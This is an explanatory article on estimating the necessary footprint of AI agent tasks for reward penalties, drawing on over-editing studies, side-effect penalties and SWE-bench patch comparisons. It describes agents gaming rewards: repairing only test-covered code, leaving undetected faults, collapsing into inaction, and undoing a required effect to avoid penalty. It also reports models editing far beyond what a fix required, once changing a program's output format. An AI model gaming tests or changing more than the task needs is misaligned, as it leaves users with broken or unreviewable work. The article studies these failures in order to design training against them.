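# Estimating the necessary footprint of an agent task from reference solutions

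## What a task needs, and why a penalty must estimate it

An AI agent is a language model that completes tasks using tools that let it run commands, edit files, install packages and call other programs. It can complete a task and still change more than the task required. Suppose a user asks an agent to stop an invoicing program from crashing on 29 February. The agent corrects both copies of the program's faulty date routine, which takes 40 changed lines. It also renames variables in neighbouring functions, rewrites their comments and reformats a file it only needed to read, which changes another 50 lines. The tests pass and the crash is gone, so the agent gets a perfect score for task success. But a reviewer now has to read 90 changed lines instead of 40, and any of the extra 50 may contain a new fault.

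The *footprint* of an agent's work is what it uses or changes while doing a task, counted in some unit such as lines, files, packages, tool calls or database records. The *necessary footprint* is the smallest footprint with which the agent can do the task properly. In the invoicing example it is 40 lines, by stipulation. Outside invented examples hardly anyone knows the figure. A working solution proves only that the necessary footprint is no larger than its own, and to prove that it is no smaller, someone would have to rule out every smaller solution. Anyone who wants to penalize waste therefore works with an estimate, and *excess* means the part of an attempt's footprint that lies above that estimate. (An *attempt* is one complete run of the model on a task; papers usually call it a rollout.)

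The word "properly" matters because an agent can pass the tests without doing the task. If the tests exercise only one copy of the date routine, an agent that repairs only that copy will pass with a footprint smaller than 40 lines.

### The excess formula and its two errors

In reinforcement learning on task success, the model attempts a task, an automatic check such as a test suite returns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), described in its general form in *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026). The model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation. Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and suppresses those with a negative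 one. If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

That last property explains why training on success alone leaves waste in place. The 40-line repair and the 90-line repair both score 1, so nothing pushes the model from the second towards the first. The obvious correction subtracts something for excess:

reward = success − weight × max(0, footprint − estimate)

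The "max" keeps the penalty at zero for any attempt at or below the estimate, so the agent gains nothing by shrinking its work further. With a weight of 0.01 per line, three attempts that pass the invoicing task's tests earn the following rewards.

| Attempt | Lines changed | Estimate 40 (right) | Estimate 10 (too low) | Estimate 100 (too high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs both copies | 40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
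| Repairs both copies and tidies elsewhere | 90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Repairs only the copy that the tests exercise | 15 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

If the estimate is right, only the untidy attempt loses reward. The partial repair still earns the same reward as the full one because of a flaw in the tests, but the penalty doesn't favor the partial repair.

With an estimate of 10, the partial repair earns the highest reward. The group's average is about 0.62, so the partial repair has an advantage of +0.33 and the full repair only +0.08. Training reinforces the incomplete work four times as strongly, and the model learns to skip work that the task needed. An estimate of 100 produces the opposite failure. All three rewards are equal, so no attempt has an advantage, and the model can keep adding 50 needless lines without penalty.

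Better tests only partly limit the damage from a low estimate. If the tests catch the partial repair, its score falls to −0.05 and the full repair scores higher, at 0.70. But a complete solution scores higher than doing nothing only while the weight times the shortfall in the estimate is below 1, which at this weight means a shortfall of less than 100 lines. If a task needs 400 lines and the estimate is 40, an agent that completes the task scores 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, while an agent that changes nothing scores 0. An estimate that is too low is generally more dangerous than one that is too high, and some designs add slack, a margin above the estimate within which an attempt incurs no penalty.

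### Why a flat penalty on all footprint fails

A simpler scheme would drop the estimate and penalize every line or every call. Similar penalties are common for tool calls. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists rewards that minimize tool use among the principles that work on agent efficiency has converged on. But the paper counts an agent as efficient only if it keeps task quality acceptable, and a flat penalty does nothing to ensure that.

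A flat penalty is the excess formula with an estimate of zero. Under GRPO, it gives the same advantages as any estimate that every attempt in the group exceeds, because such an estimate raises every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes that amount. In the table, for example, changing the estimate of 10 to 0 would leave the advantages unchanged. A flat penalty therefore has the full error of a low estimate on every task.

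A small penalty weight does not reliably help. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only because of the penalty. Dividing by their standard deviation then cancels the weight almost entirely, so a tiny weight moves the model about as strongly as a large one. When every attempt fails, the rewards again differ only because of the penalty, and the attempt that did the least scores highest.

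Li and Shi tested the extreme case, a penalty with no reward for success. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step of a proof, and compared five training signals on three random seeds each. One signal consisted only of a deduction for steps that produced an error. With that signal, success fell to essentially zero on all three seeds, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. Adding a credit for good steps to the same penalty prevented the collapse on only one of three seeds, while the signals without any penalty avoided it on every seed. Li and Shi caution that results at this scale vary a lot between runs, and they are more confident in the pattern than in the magnitudes.

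The deduction in that experiment was for errors, not footprint. If anything, the problem is worse with a flat footprint penalty, because it also penalizes the agent for correct steps.

Penalties can work well when they have a clear target and are combined with a reward for success. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through shell commands, Li and Shi combined a success reward with a penalty for harmful actions such as destructive commands. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and the agent issued about three times as many productive commands. The success rate was statistically the same as without the penalty, though at around 10% this small model's rate had little room to fall. A fixed rule could identify the harmful actions as they happened, but no such rule exists for footprint in general. Installing a package may be necessary for one task and wasteful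 in another, so judging it requires some idea of what the task needs.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a general instruction to use fewer tools can also suppress necessary calls. Its benchmark has 18 environments with easy, medium and hard tasks. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask about an invented entity that a model can only learn about by looking it up. Llama-3.3-70B overused tools under a neutral prompt, making 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When told that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, the models made fewer calls at every difficulty level, even where they needed them. The paper divides the change in accuracy by the number of calls saved per task. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, the loss per saved call was 17.3 percentage points on easy tasks, 24.1 on medium ones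 and 42.4 on hard ones.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the model. Llama-3.3-70B became slightly more accurate on easy and medium tasks as it made fewer calls, and on hard tasks it lost only half a point per saved call. The reduction in calls also came from a prompt, not from training. A model trained with a penalty might learn which calls to drop, if the reward still gives enough weight to success, so these figures illustrate the risk but don't measure its size in training.

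Sun and colleagues labelled a tool call unnecessary when the model could answer correctly without tools, so whether a call is necessary depends on both the task and the model. For example, a calculator is necessary only for a model that can't multiply large numbers unaided. A reference solution from a person or a stronger model can therefore underestimate how many calls the model in training needs. They also found that a simple classifier could predict necessity from the model's internal activations before it began to answer. Using that prediction to guide each decision according to need cut calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy, while the baseline with a similar cut lost about five times as much accuracy.

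### Earlier penalties, measured against doing nothing

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem before language-model agents existed. They wanted agents to avoid side effects without a list of every possible one, and their usual approach was to penalize change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form, in which the agent receives at each step the task reward minus β times the deviation of the current state from a baseline state. The paper's own measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with the baseline.

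In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must cross a room with a vase on the shortest path. In another, it must make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so both incur the penalty, but only breaking the vase is avoidable. They rely on β to make the penalty outweigh the little time saved by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for making the omelette. This works if β is right, but the deviation measure itself contains no information about what the task requires. In their experiments, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance, judged by a score that was hidden from the agent and represented the designer's true preferences. That is reasonable for comparing penalties in toy worlds, but someone who had such a score for a real agent task could train the agent on it directly.

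The choice of baseline can also cause a penalty to fall on the effect that the task requires. In another of their toy worlds, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty. The "stepwise inaction" baseline removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, but a required action can still incur a penalty when the agent takes it.

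Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, kept the comparison with inaction but used it to measure changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal, their method, attainable utility preservation, compares how well the agent could do after an action with how well it could do after a no-op, an action with no effect. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by a scaling term and multiplied by a weight, λ. In the paper's small grid worlds, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects.

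In the same experiments, the agent was penalized for an effect the task required. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of the auxiliary goals, so the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly 1. The task reward was also 1, so the net reward for success was 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and lowering λ until the agent acts effectively. Each reduction permits a little more impact, so the procedure is in effect a search for the necessary impact by experiment. It depends on useful behaviour appearing before harmful behaviour does, and in one of the grid worlds side effects returned once λ became small. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) later automated part of this adjustment by tuning λ while the agent runs, with statistical guarantees on the long-run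 rate of undesirable outcomes.

For coding and computer-use agents, the search has a simpler limitation: how much an agent should be allowed to change depends on the task. A setting loose enough to let an agent migrate 300 files will also let it rewrite everything around a two-line bug. The designer would have to repeat the search for each task, and each result would be an estimate of that task's necessary footprint. The excess formula makes this estimate explicit by comparing the agent's actions with doing the task without unnecessary changes, rather than with doing nothing.

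### Where an estimate can come from

Whether an action is necessary for a task is separate from whether the user or operator has authorized it. Deleting a record may be the only way to fulfil a request and still be forbidden, and an agent with full write access to a codebase may make many changes that the task doesn't need.

Designers have four main sources for an estimate. The most direct is a reference solution, such as a repair or a sequence of steps, written by a person or constructed along with the task. Where no reference exists, designers can use the model's own successful attempts, since the smallest proper success in a group gives an upper bound on the necessary footprint. They can also set a task budget, which is the footprint allotted to a particular task before training starts. Finally, they can list the changes the task permits and treat all others as excess.

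## Code repairs whose smallest fix is known

Someone who deliberately breaks a working program knows at least one way to repair it, which is to undo the break. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, used this to build repair tasks with reference solutions. They wanted to measure over-editing, where a model fixes a fault but changes more code than the fault requires, and then to train a model to avoid it.

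The 400 repair tasks come from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with correct solutions and tests. Each solution was damaged in one or two small ways. A "<" might become "<=", a loop might run one step too far, or a plus might become a minus. A task was kept only if the damaged function failed the original tests. One fault was added to 232 functions and two to the other 168. The functions average about ten lines, and the gold repair reverses the injected changes. Half of the gold repairs change a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none changes more than two lines.

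For the single-token half, the gold repair is provably the smallest, because the original function fails and any repair has to change at least one token. For the other half, the gold repair is small and certainly works, but a smaller one might also pass the tests.

### Excess edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two pieces of code is the smallest number of tokens that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Zhu and colleagues divide it by the token count of the longer piece, so their distance d runs from 0 to 1. If C is the corrupted function, G the gold repair and M the model's repair, then

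excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Take a function that should count the prices at or above a limit:

```
count = 0
for price in prices:
    if price > limit:
        count += 1
return count
```

The ">" should be ">=". The code has 18 tokens and the gold repair replaces one, so d(G, C) is 1/18, or about 0.056. Suppose a model makes that replacement and also adds a check at the top that returns 0 if `prices` is `None`. The check adds 7 tokens, so the model has changed 8 tokens and the result is 25 tokens long. The result's distance is 8/25 = 0.32 and its excess is 0.264. If the model also renames `count` to `total` in all three places, the distance rises to 11/25 = 0.44 and the excess to 0.384.

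The measure excludes comments and formatting, so two of the needless changes in the invoicing example would not count. It also depends on the length of the function. In a function of 110 tokens, the benchmark's average, the same seven-token check would produce an excess of only about 0.06.

To test whether the measure agrees with human judgment, Zhu and colleagues asked three developers to compare 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority preferred one repair, they chose the one with lower excess 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% of the time for faithfulness to the original. The developers were volunteers who knew the researchers personally, but they didn't see the scores.

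It is harder to tell whether a particular repair contains unnecessary edits. One annotator examined 100 passing repairs with high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were valid alternative fixes. The other 4 were unclear. Excluding those 4, 82.3% of the repairs contained unnecessary edits (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%).

The 17 alternative fixes have excess because they are longer than the gold repair, but a reviewer would find nothing in them to remove. Using the measure as a penalty would therefore reduce the reward for roughly one in six high-excess repairs because the model chose a different fix, even with references this good.

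A small excess is a weaker sign of waste than a large one. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the kinds of over-editing in 8,195 passing repairs from five frontier models, without showing it the excess scores or the source of each repair. It found over-editing in 98% of repairs with an excess of 0.5 or more, but in only 35% of those with an excess between 0 and 0.1. The labels come from a model, though other models mostly agreed with them on a sample. The results suggest that a penalty should allow some slack, because most repairs slightly larger than the gold repair contain no recognizable over-editing.

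### How much models over-edit

In one task, a loop boundary was off by one. Changing a single line fixes it, and Zhu and colleagues confirmed that this change passes all five of the task's tests. GPT-5.4 also passed all five, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion, handling of missing values and resampling of a curve. Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 frontier models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

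Models with similar success rates can differ in how much they edit beyond the smallest fix. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 repaired 80.8% of the 400 functions on the first attempt and Mistral Medium repaired 80.2%, but GPT-5.5's mean excess was 0.299 and Mistral Medium's was 0.132. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than both models on both measures, with 91.8% success and a mean excess of 0.070, so a model can keep its edits small without repairing fewer functions.

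Newer models still over-edit. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on programs with injected single-line faults. It passed 86.1% of the tasks but edited 4.1 lines on average, and an average of 61.5% of its edited lines were necessary for the repair.

Some of the excess changes what a program does, as well as burdening reviewers. Zhu and colleagues examined the 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. Nearly two thirds added broad checks or fallbacks, and a similar share solved the task again in a different way instead of patching the existing code. About a third changed the function's output or side effects. In one such case, GPT-5.5 had to fix a program that wrote processor measurements as one record per line. Its repair passed the tests but wrote the measurements as a single JSON array, which could break any other program that reads the file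 line by line.

Models over-edit less when they are told to preserve the original code. The standard prompt was an instruction to fix and complete the function, and a second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 model settings, the addition lowered mean excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised first-attempt success by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings. Mean excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, but hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

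For tools, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found that an instruction to economize also suppressed calls that the task needed. The difference probably lies in the tasks. When the necessary footprint is one or two tokens, an instruction to change less can suppress almost nothing the task needs. Zhu and colleagues also tried stricter wording on Qwen3-14B, a smaller open-weight model. A limit of three edited lines reduced mean excess from 0.123 to 0.024, and success stayed about the same as with the standard prompt. No gold repair needs more than two lines, so every task in the benchmark can be solved within that limit. On a larger task, the same limit could rule out every correct solution.

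### Turning excess into a reward

To make the habit last without an instruction, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. They injected between one and ten faults into each of 4,141 programs from DeepCoder, another collection of coding problems. In the reinforcement learning version, the model made 16 attempts at each program, and every attempt received one of two rewards:

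- if the repair passes the tests: 0.1 − excess
- if it fails or the code can't be parsed: −0.2

Applied to the price-counting function, this gives the following rewards.

| Repair | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the comparison only | 0 | 0.100 |
| Corrects it and adds the `None` check | 0.264 | −0.164 |
| Corrects it, adds the check and renames `count` | 0.384 | −0.284 |
| Leaves the fault in place | not used | −0.200 |

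A passing repair with an excess of exactly 0.3 scores 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, the same as a failure. With any larger excess, it scores lower than a failing one, as in the third row.

One advantage of the reward over a flat penalty is that all failures score −0.2 whatever their size, so a model can't improve the score of a failed attempt by doing less. Returning the broken code unchanged also counts as a failure. This removes much of the incentive behind the inaction trap that Li and Shi described.

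But the 0.3 threshold can make training discourage successful repairs when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail and one passes by rewriting the function, with an excess of 0.5. The rewrite scores −0.4 and each failure scores −0.2, for a group average of −0.2125. Each failure then has an advantage of +0.0125 and the rewrite has an advantage of −0.1875, so training makes the only working repair less likely.

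Such repairs aren't rare, since a quarter of the 8,195 passing repairs from the five frontier models had an excess above 0.3. On these tasks the low score is defensible, because a much smaller repair always exists and the model can learn to find it. Where the reference might be wrong, a designer would want every success to score above every failure. Setting the failure reward at −0.9 would guarantee this, because distance can't exceed 1 and so a passing repair always earns more than −0.9.

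Zhan and colleagues obtain the same guarantee differently. They standardize the test result and the edit-quality score separately within each group, then add them with fixed weights. They prove that with six attempts per group, every passing attempt has a higher advantage than every failing one as long as the weight on edit quality is below 0.37, and they set that weight to one third.

### Training methods compared

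Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other ways of training on the same damaged programs. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the gold repairs. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning has the model generate eight repairs for each program and trains it on the three passing ones closest to the gold repair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also starts from eight repairs but trains the model to prefer the passing repair closest to the gold repair over the one furthest from it.

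The tests of each trained model covered the kinds of fault it had seen in training and 20 new kinds, such as swapping "break" and "continue" in a loop. Another test, LiveCodeBench, measured general coding ability. The model scored 32.6% on it before training.

| Method | Success, seen faults | Success, new faults | Excess, new faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
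| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to undo the particular faults it had seen. On new faults, its success rate fell by half, and its very low excess was measured only on the minority of repairs that still passed. The model's general coding ability also dropped by 14.9 points. Reinforcement learning was about as successful as DPO on new faults, with roughly half the excess and no loss on LiveCodeBench.

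One plausible reason is that supervised training teaches the model to copy the gold repair, while the reinforcement learning reward uses only the repair's size, so the model is free to find its own fix.

Reinforcement learning had 16 attempts per program and the two sampling methods had eight, which might have given it an unfair advantage. With eight attempts, it still reached 76.3% success and an excess of 0.030 on new faults. In another check, every program in training and testing had exactly one fault. The untrained model succeeded on 74.5% of tasks with an excess of 0.089. After reinforcement learning, success was 75.3% and excess was 0.024. DPO reduced excess further, to 0.013, but its success fell to 64.0%.

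Zhu and colleagues then changed the reward to see which parts of it mattered. The results below are again for new kinds of fault.

| Reward | Success | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Edit size and code complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 |
| Correctness and edit size (the full reward) | 78.2% | 0.050 |

A reward for correctness alone produced repairs that worked but were larger than necessary, and *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) likewise found that edits grew during correctness-only training. Adding a penalty for excess edits removed most of the excess, and success was also higher. Adding a penalty for complexity, meaning extra branches and nesting, made the results worse, and the repairs added even more complexity than those from the correctness-only reward. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the complexity score is too coarse for such small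 repairs.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the high success of the edit-only reward to the dataset, in which a correct solution is one with minimal edits. But the smallest possible edit is to return the broken code unchanged, which always fails, so their explanation works only if something in the edit-only reward still ruled this out. The result is not evidence that designers can drop the reward for success, especially on tasks that need large changes.

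Training also led to smaller edits on real bugs. Zhu and colleagues tested the models on single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, although training had used only injected Python faults. After training, the four-billion-parameter model changed 35.3 tokens per passing repair, down from 51.9, and its mean excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. The 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074. Pass rates barely changed and were very low, at about 7% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. The smaller edits therefore come from the few bugs these models could fix, which are probably the easier ones.

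### Checking which edits were needed

Zhan and colleagues object to any reward based on edit size. In samples from two untrained models, they found that smaller edits correlated only weakly with passing the tests (0.13 and 0.14). They argue that a model trained to make small edits will therefore succeed less often. They showed such a drop for the reward in QiMeng-PRepair and for a method that trims patches after the model has written them, but they didn't train a model with Zhu and colleagues' reward. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, success rose when they added the penalty for excess.

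Their alternative still relies on injected faults with known repairs, but it uses tests to judge each edit. For each fault, a program starts from the fully repaired code, replaces the reference fix for that fault with the model's edit, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model has fixed that fault. The program then looks for the smallest part of the edit that still passes the tests. If the model edited four lines and one would have been enough, its precision is one quarter. The reward combines this precision with the share of faults fixed and the overall test result.

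On single-line faults, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward edited 3.0 lines on average, compared with 13.8 after training on tests alone. The pass rates were nearly the same, at 55.3% and 55.1%.

The method gives full credit to a fix that differs from the reference but is equally short. This only partly solves the problem of the 17 alternative fixes in the audit, because the number of lines counted as needed can't exceed the size of the reference fix plus a small tolerance. A valid but much longer fix therefore still loses reward.

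### Where the known repair stops helping

The reward used by Zhu and colleagues penalizes excess but also favors repairs smaller than the gold repair. Unlike the general excess formula, it lets excess fall below zero, so these smaller repairs receive a reward above 0.1.

That creates an incentive to leave faults that the tests don't detect. Suppose a 100-token program has six faults of one token each and the tests detect only four. A full repair has zero excess and earns 0.10. Repairing only the four detected faults gives a distance of 0.04, compared with 0.06 for the gold repair, so the excess is −0.02 and the repair earns 0.12. Such programs can enter the training data because the filter requires only that the damaged program as a whole fails its tests.

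After supervised fine-tuning, 21.3% of the correct repairs of new faults changed fewer tokens than the reference, compared with about 6% for the other three methods combined. Some of these may be valid shorter fixes, and others may be partial repairs that the tests missed. A floor at zero would remove the extra reward for partial repairs.

Because there is no floor, the reference also matters less in training than the formula suggests. When all attempts in a group pass, the gold distance cancels out of the advantages, leaving a flat penalty on edit size. The reference affects training only in groups with both passes and failures, where it helps determine how large a successful edit can be before it scores below a failure. The method works on these tasks largely because their correct repairs are small and failed attempts score no higher for being smaller.

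Zhu and colleagues limit their claims to local repair and exclude refactoring, new features and open-ended code generation, where large changes are often intended. If a task requires changing 60% of a function but the designer assumes a gold distance of 0.02, a perfect solution has an excess of 0.58 and earns −0.48, which is less than the −0.2 an agent earns by leaving the function unchanged.

The formula could handle refactors and new features if the gold distance were right, but fault injection can't supply that distance. A refactor starts from code that already works, so there is no fault to undo. For a new feature, a designer could delete an existing feature from a finished program and ask the model to restore it. The deleted code would be a working reference, but it would be only one of many possible implementations and might not be close to the smallest.

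## Developers' patches as a measure of the necessary change

Many real bugs come with a repair that a developer made, though the smallest possible repair isn't known. The benchmark SWE-bench collects such repairs from open-source Python projects. Each task consists of a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) and the project's code from before the fix. The developer's merged change is called the gold patch. The tests that came with it are stored separately, and at least one of them must fail before the gold patch is applied and pass afterward. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers checked.

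A gold patch, like any working solution, gives only an upper bound on the necessary footprint, and the developer may have had aims besides fixing the issue.

### How agents' patches compare

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared successful patches from 28 repair systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the gold patches. For each solved issue, they divided the size of the system's patch by the size of the gold patch, then averaged these ratios for each system.

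All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did. The median excess was 122% in total changes (lines added plus lines deleted) and 81% in net changes (lines added minus lines deleted). The median excess in edited files was only 13%, and five systems edited slightly fewer files than the developers. A penalty based on the number of edited files would therefore miss most of the excess in changed lines.

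Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, made 18% more total changes than the gold patches, while a system from Zai made over 15,000% more. The four systems that exceeded the gold patches by more than 1,000% were also the ones that most often left test files or bug-reproduction scripts in their patches. Zai's system did so in 320 of its 341 solved issues. Leftover scripts are unnecessary, but a new test can be a proper part of a fix. Since the gold patch excludes the developer's own tests, a fair comparison has to exclude tests from the agent's patch too.

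Averaging ratios also gives a lot of weight to issues with tiny gold patches. Replacing one line counts as two changes, one deletion and one addition. If an agent makes the same replacement and leaves behind a 20-line script, it has made 22 changes, 1,000% more than the gold patch.

### Why requests for small patches seemed not to work

Luo and colleagues also found that systems' patches exceeded the gold patches by 209% in total changes when the prompt included an explicit instruction to keep the patch small, and by 191% when it did not. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that an instruction to preserve the original code made repairs to single functions smaller.

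Zhu and colleagues changed the instruction but kept the model and tasks the same. Luo and colleagues compared systems that also differed in their models, tools and procedures, and they describe their result as an association rather than a causal effect. Someone whose system writes bloated patches has a good reason to add an instruction against them, so these instructions may be most common where the problem is worst.

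Agents working on a whole project also make unnecessary changes for a reason that doesn't apply to a model rewriting one function. In *TRIM*, Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) traced these changes to the agent's search for a fix. The agent edits, runs the tests and edits again, and once the tests pass it often leaves its earlier guesses in place. In one Linux kernel repair, an agent changed 21 lines over three rounds, but only three of those lines were needed, and they matched the developer's fix. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues also found that systems that repeatedly revised their patches exceeded the gold patches by 406%, compared with 96% for the others. Instructing an agent at the start to keep its changes small may therefore make each edit smaller without making the agent clean up afterwards.

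Asking a model to be concise can shrink a large patch if the patch is already finished. Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the issue, the relevant code and a completed patch, and asked for a more concise version. For patches by SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, the average excess fell from 691% to 42%. But the number of solved issues also fell, from 333 to 303, and the other three systems lost between 29 and 44 solved issues each. The model did not reliably keep the parts that the patches needed.

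### Training a second model to trim patches

Luo and colleagues' own solution, RECAP, is a smaller model trained for this job and based on the open-weight Qwen-3.5-27B. It takes the same information and returns a shorter patch. Most of its 5,540 training examples came from concise developer patches that GPT-5.2 had inflated with needless helpers, rewrites and special cases. Luo and colleagues first trained RECAP to turn the inflated patches back into the originals. They then used direct preference optimization to train it to favor the developer's patch over its own larger attempts.

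The table shows the results of trimming every patch from four systems. Excess is measured in total changes relative to the gold patch, and each system attempted 500 issues.

| System | Excess before | Excess after | Solved before | Solved after | Fixes broken | Fixes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 18% | −10% | 254 | 258 | 27 | 31 |
| SWE-agent | 691% | 25% | 333 | 357 | 19 | 43 |
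| Moatless | 133% | 5% | 354 | 350 | 28 | 24 |
| OpenHands | 127% | −3% | 359 | 363 | 19 | 23 |

The number of solved issues barely changed for three of the systems because losses and gains nearly cancelled out. Across all four, trimming broke 93 of 1,300 working fixes, or about 7%, and turned 121 failed patches into working ones. The gains show that the model does more than trim. Its input includes the issue and the code, so it can also attempt the fix again.

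In a safer mode, RECAP runs tests and restores the original patch if the trimmed one fails. None of the four systems lost a solved issue in this mode, and each gained between 23 and 42. The tests were apparently the same ones that graded the benchmark, since there were no losses. A user with only weaker tests should expect less protection.

As with the function repairs, learning to imitate concise patches in the first stage of training was not enough to preserve correctness. After that stage alone, the model made patches smaller than an untrained model did, but an average of only 276 issues per system remained solved, compared with 293 for the untrained model and 332 for the model trained in both stages.

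### Rewarding similarity to the developer's patch

The gold patch can also serve directly as a training target. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B on GitHub issues without running any tests. Answers in the wrong format received a reward of −1. Other answers received a score between 0 and 1 for the similarity of their patch to the developer's, calculated with Python's SequenceMatcher. The score is twice the length of the matching text divided by the combined length of the two patches.

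Take a function that averages a list of prices:

```
def average(prices):
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

It crashes on an empty list, and the issue asks for it to return 0 instead. The developer adds two lines above the existing one:

```
    if not prices:
        return 0
```

Another valid fix is to divide by `max(len(prices), 1)`, which deletes one line and adds one. For simplicity, the scores below for four possible patches count whole changed lines.

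| Patch | Changed lines | Lines shared with the developer's patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's fix | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| The same check, but wrongly returning 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The developer's fix plus six needless lines | 8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Dividing by `max(len(prices), 1)` | 2 | 0 | 0.0 |

The score penalizes the needless lines, but it penalizes the alternative fix more, even though that fix works and is no larger than the developer's. Under GRPO, which Wei and colleagues used, the group's average here is 0.475, so the wrong patch gets a slightly positive advantage and the alternative fix a strongly negative one. Comparing characters instead of lines would give the alternative fix some credit for shared words, but that fix would still score far below the wrong patch.

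Zhu and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because it uses only the size of the gold repair, not its wording. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* that software issues generally have no unique correct patch, so alternative fixes are ordinary. The problem probably grows with the size of the task, because a larger change can be written in more ways.

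Wei and colleagues wanted a lightweight substitute for running tests, and the reward was useful for that. Their model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, choosing from 500 generated patches per issue, and clearly outperformed the model it was trained from. A reward can misjudge many individual patches and still improve a model on average. But this one wasn't meant to measure excess, and as a footprint penalty it would train the model to write what the developer wrote, including anything the fix didn't need.

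### How much of a developer's patch serves the fix

Developers often combine several jobs in one commit, the unit in which they record changes. They might fix a bug, rename a method and correct some comments. Researchers call such commits tangled. In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), Herzig and Zeller inspected bug fixes from five Java projects and classified 7% to 20% of each project's fixes as tangled. These figures are lower bounds because Herzig and Zeller counted only clear cases and left most commits undecided. Of the 549 fixes they could classify, 298 were tangled.

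Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) collected 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects for *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*. Four people independently labelled each of the 289,904 changed lines, and a label counted if at least three agreed. Production code, in the last column, is the program without its tests and examples.

| Purpose of the changed line | All files | Production code |
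|---|---|---|
| Fixing the bug | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Not the fix, but exact purpose disputed | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| No agreement on whether it serves the fix | 8.9% | 14.3% |

The figures for production code are the closest match to a SWE-bench gold patch, which excludes tests. About half of all changed production lines contributed to the fix. The median commit had a higher share, 75%, because some commits contained many other changes that lowered the overall figure. The commits came from Java projects, and SWE-bench selects its Python patches differently, so the percentages may not apply exactly.

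SWE-bench's data suggests a similar problem. Luo and colleagues needed concise patches for training, so they had GPT-5.2 judge 11,821 gold patches from the benchmark's training set. It accepted only 4,109 (35%) as minimal and free of common kinds of bloat. This is one model's judgment, but it makes it hard to treat every gold patch as the smallest fix.

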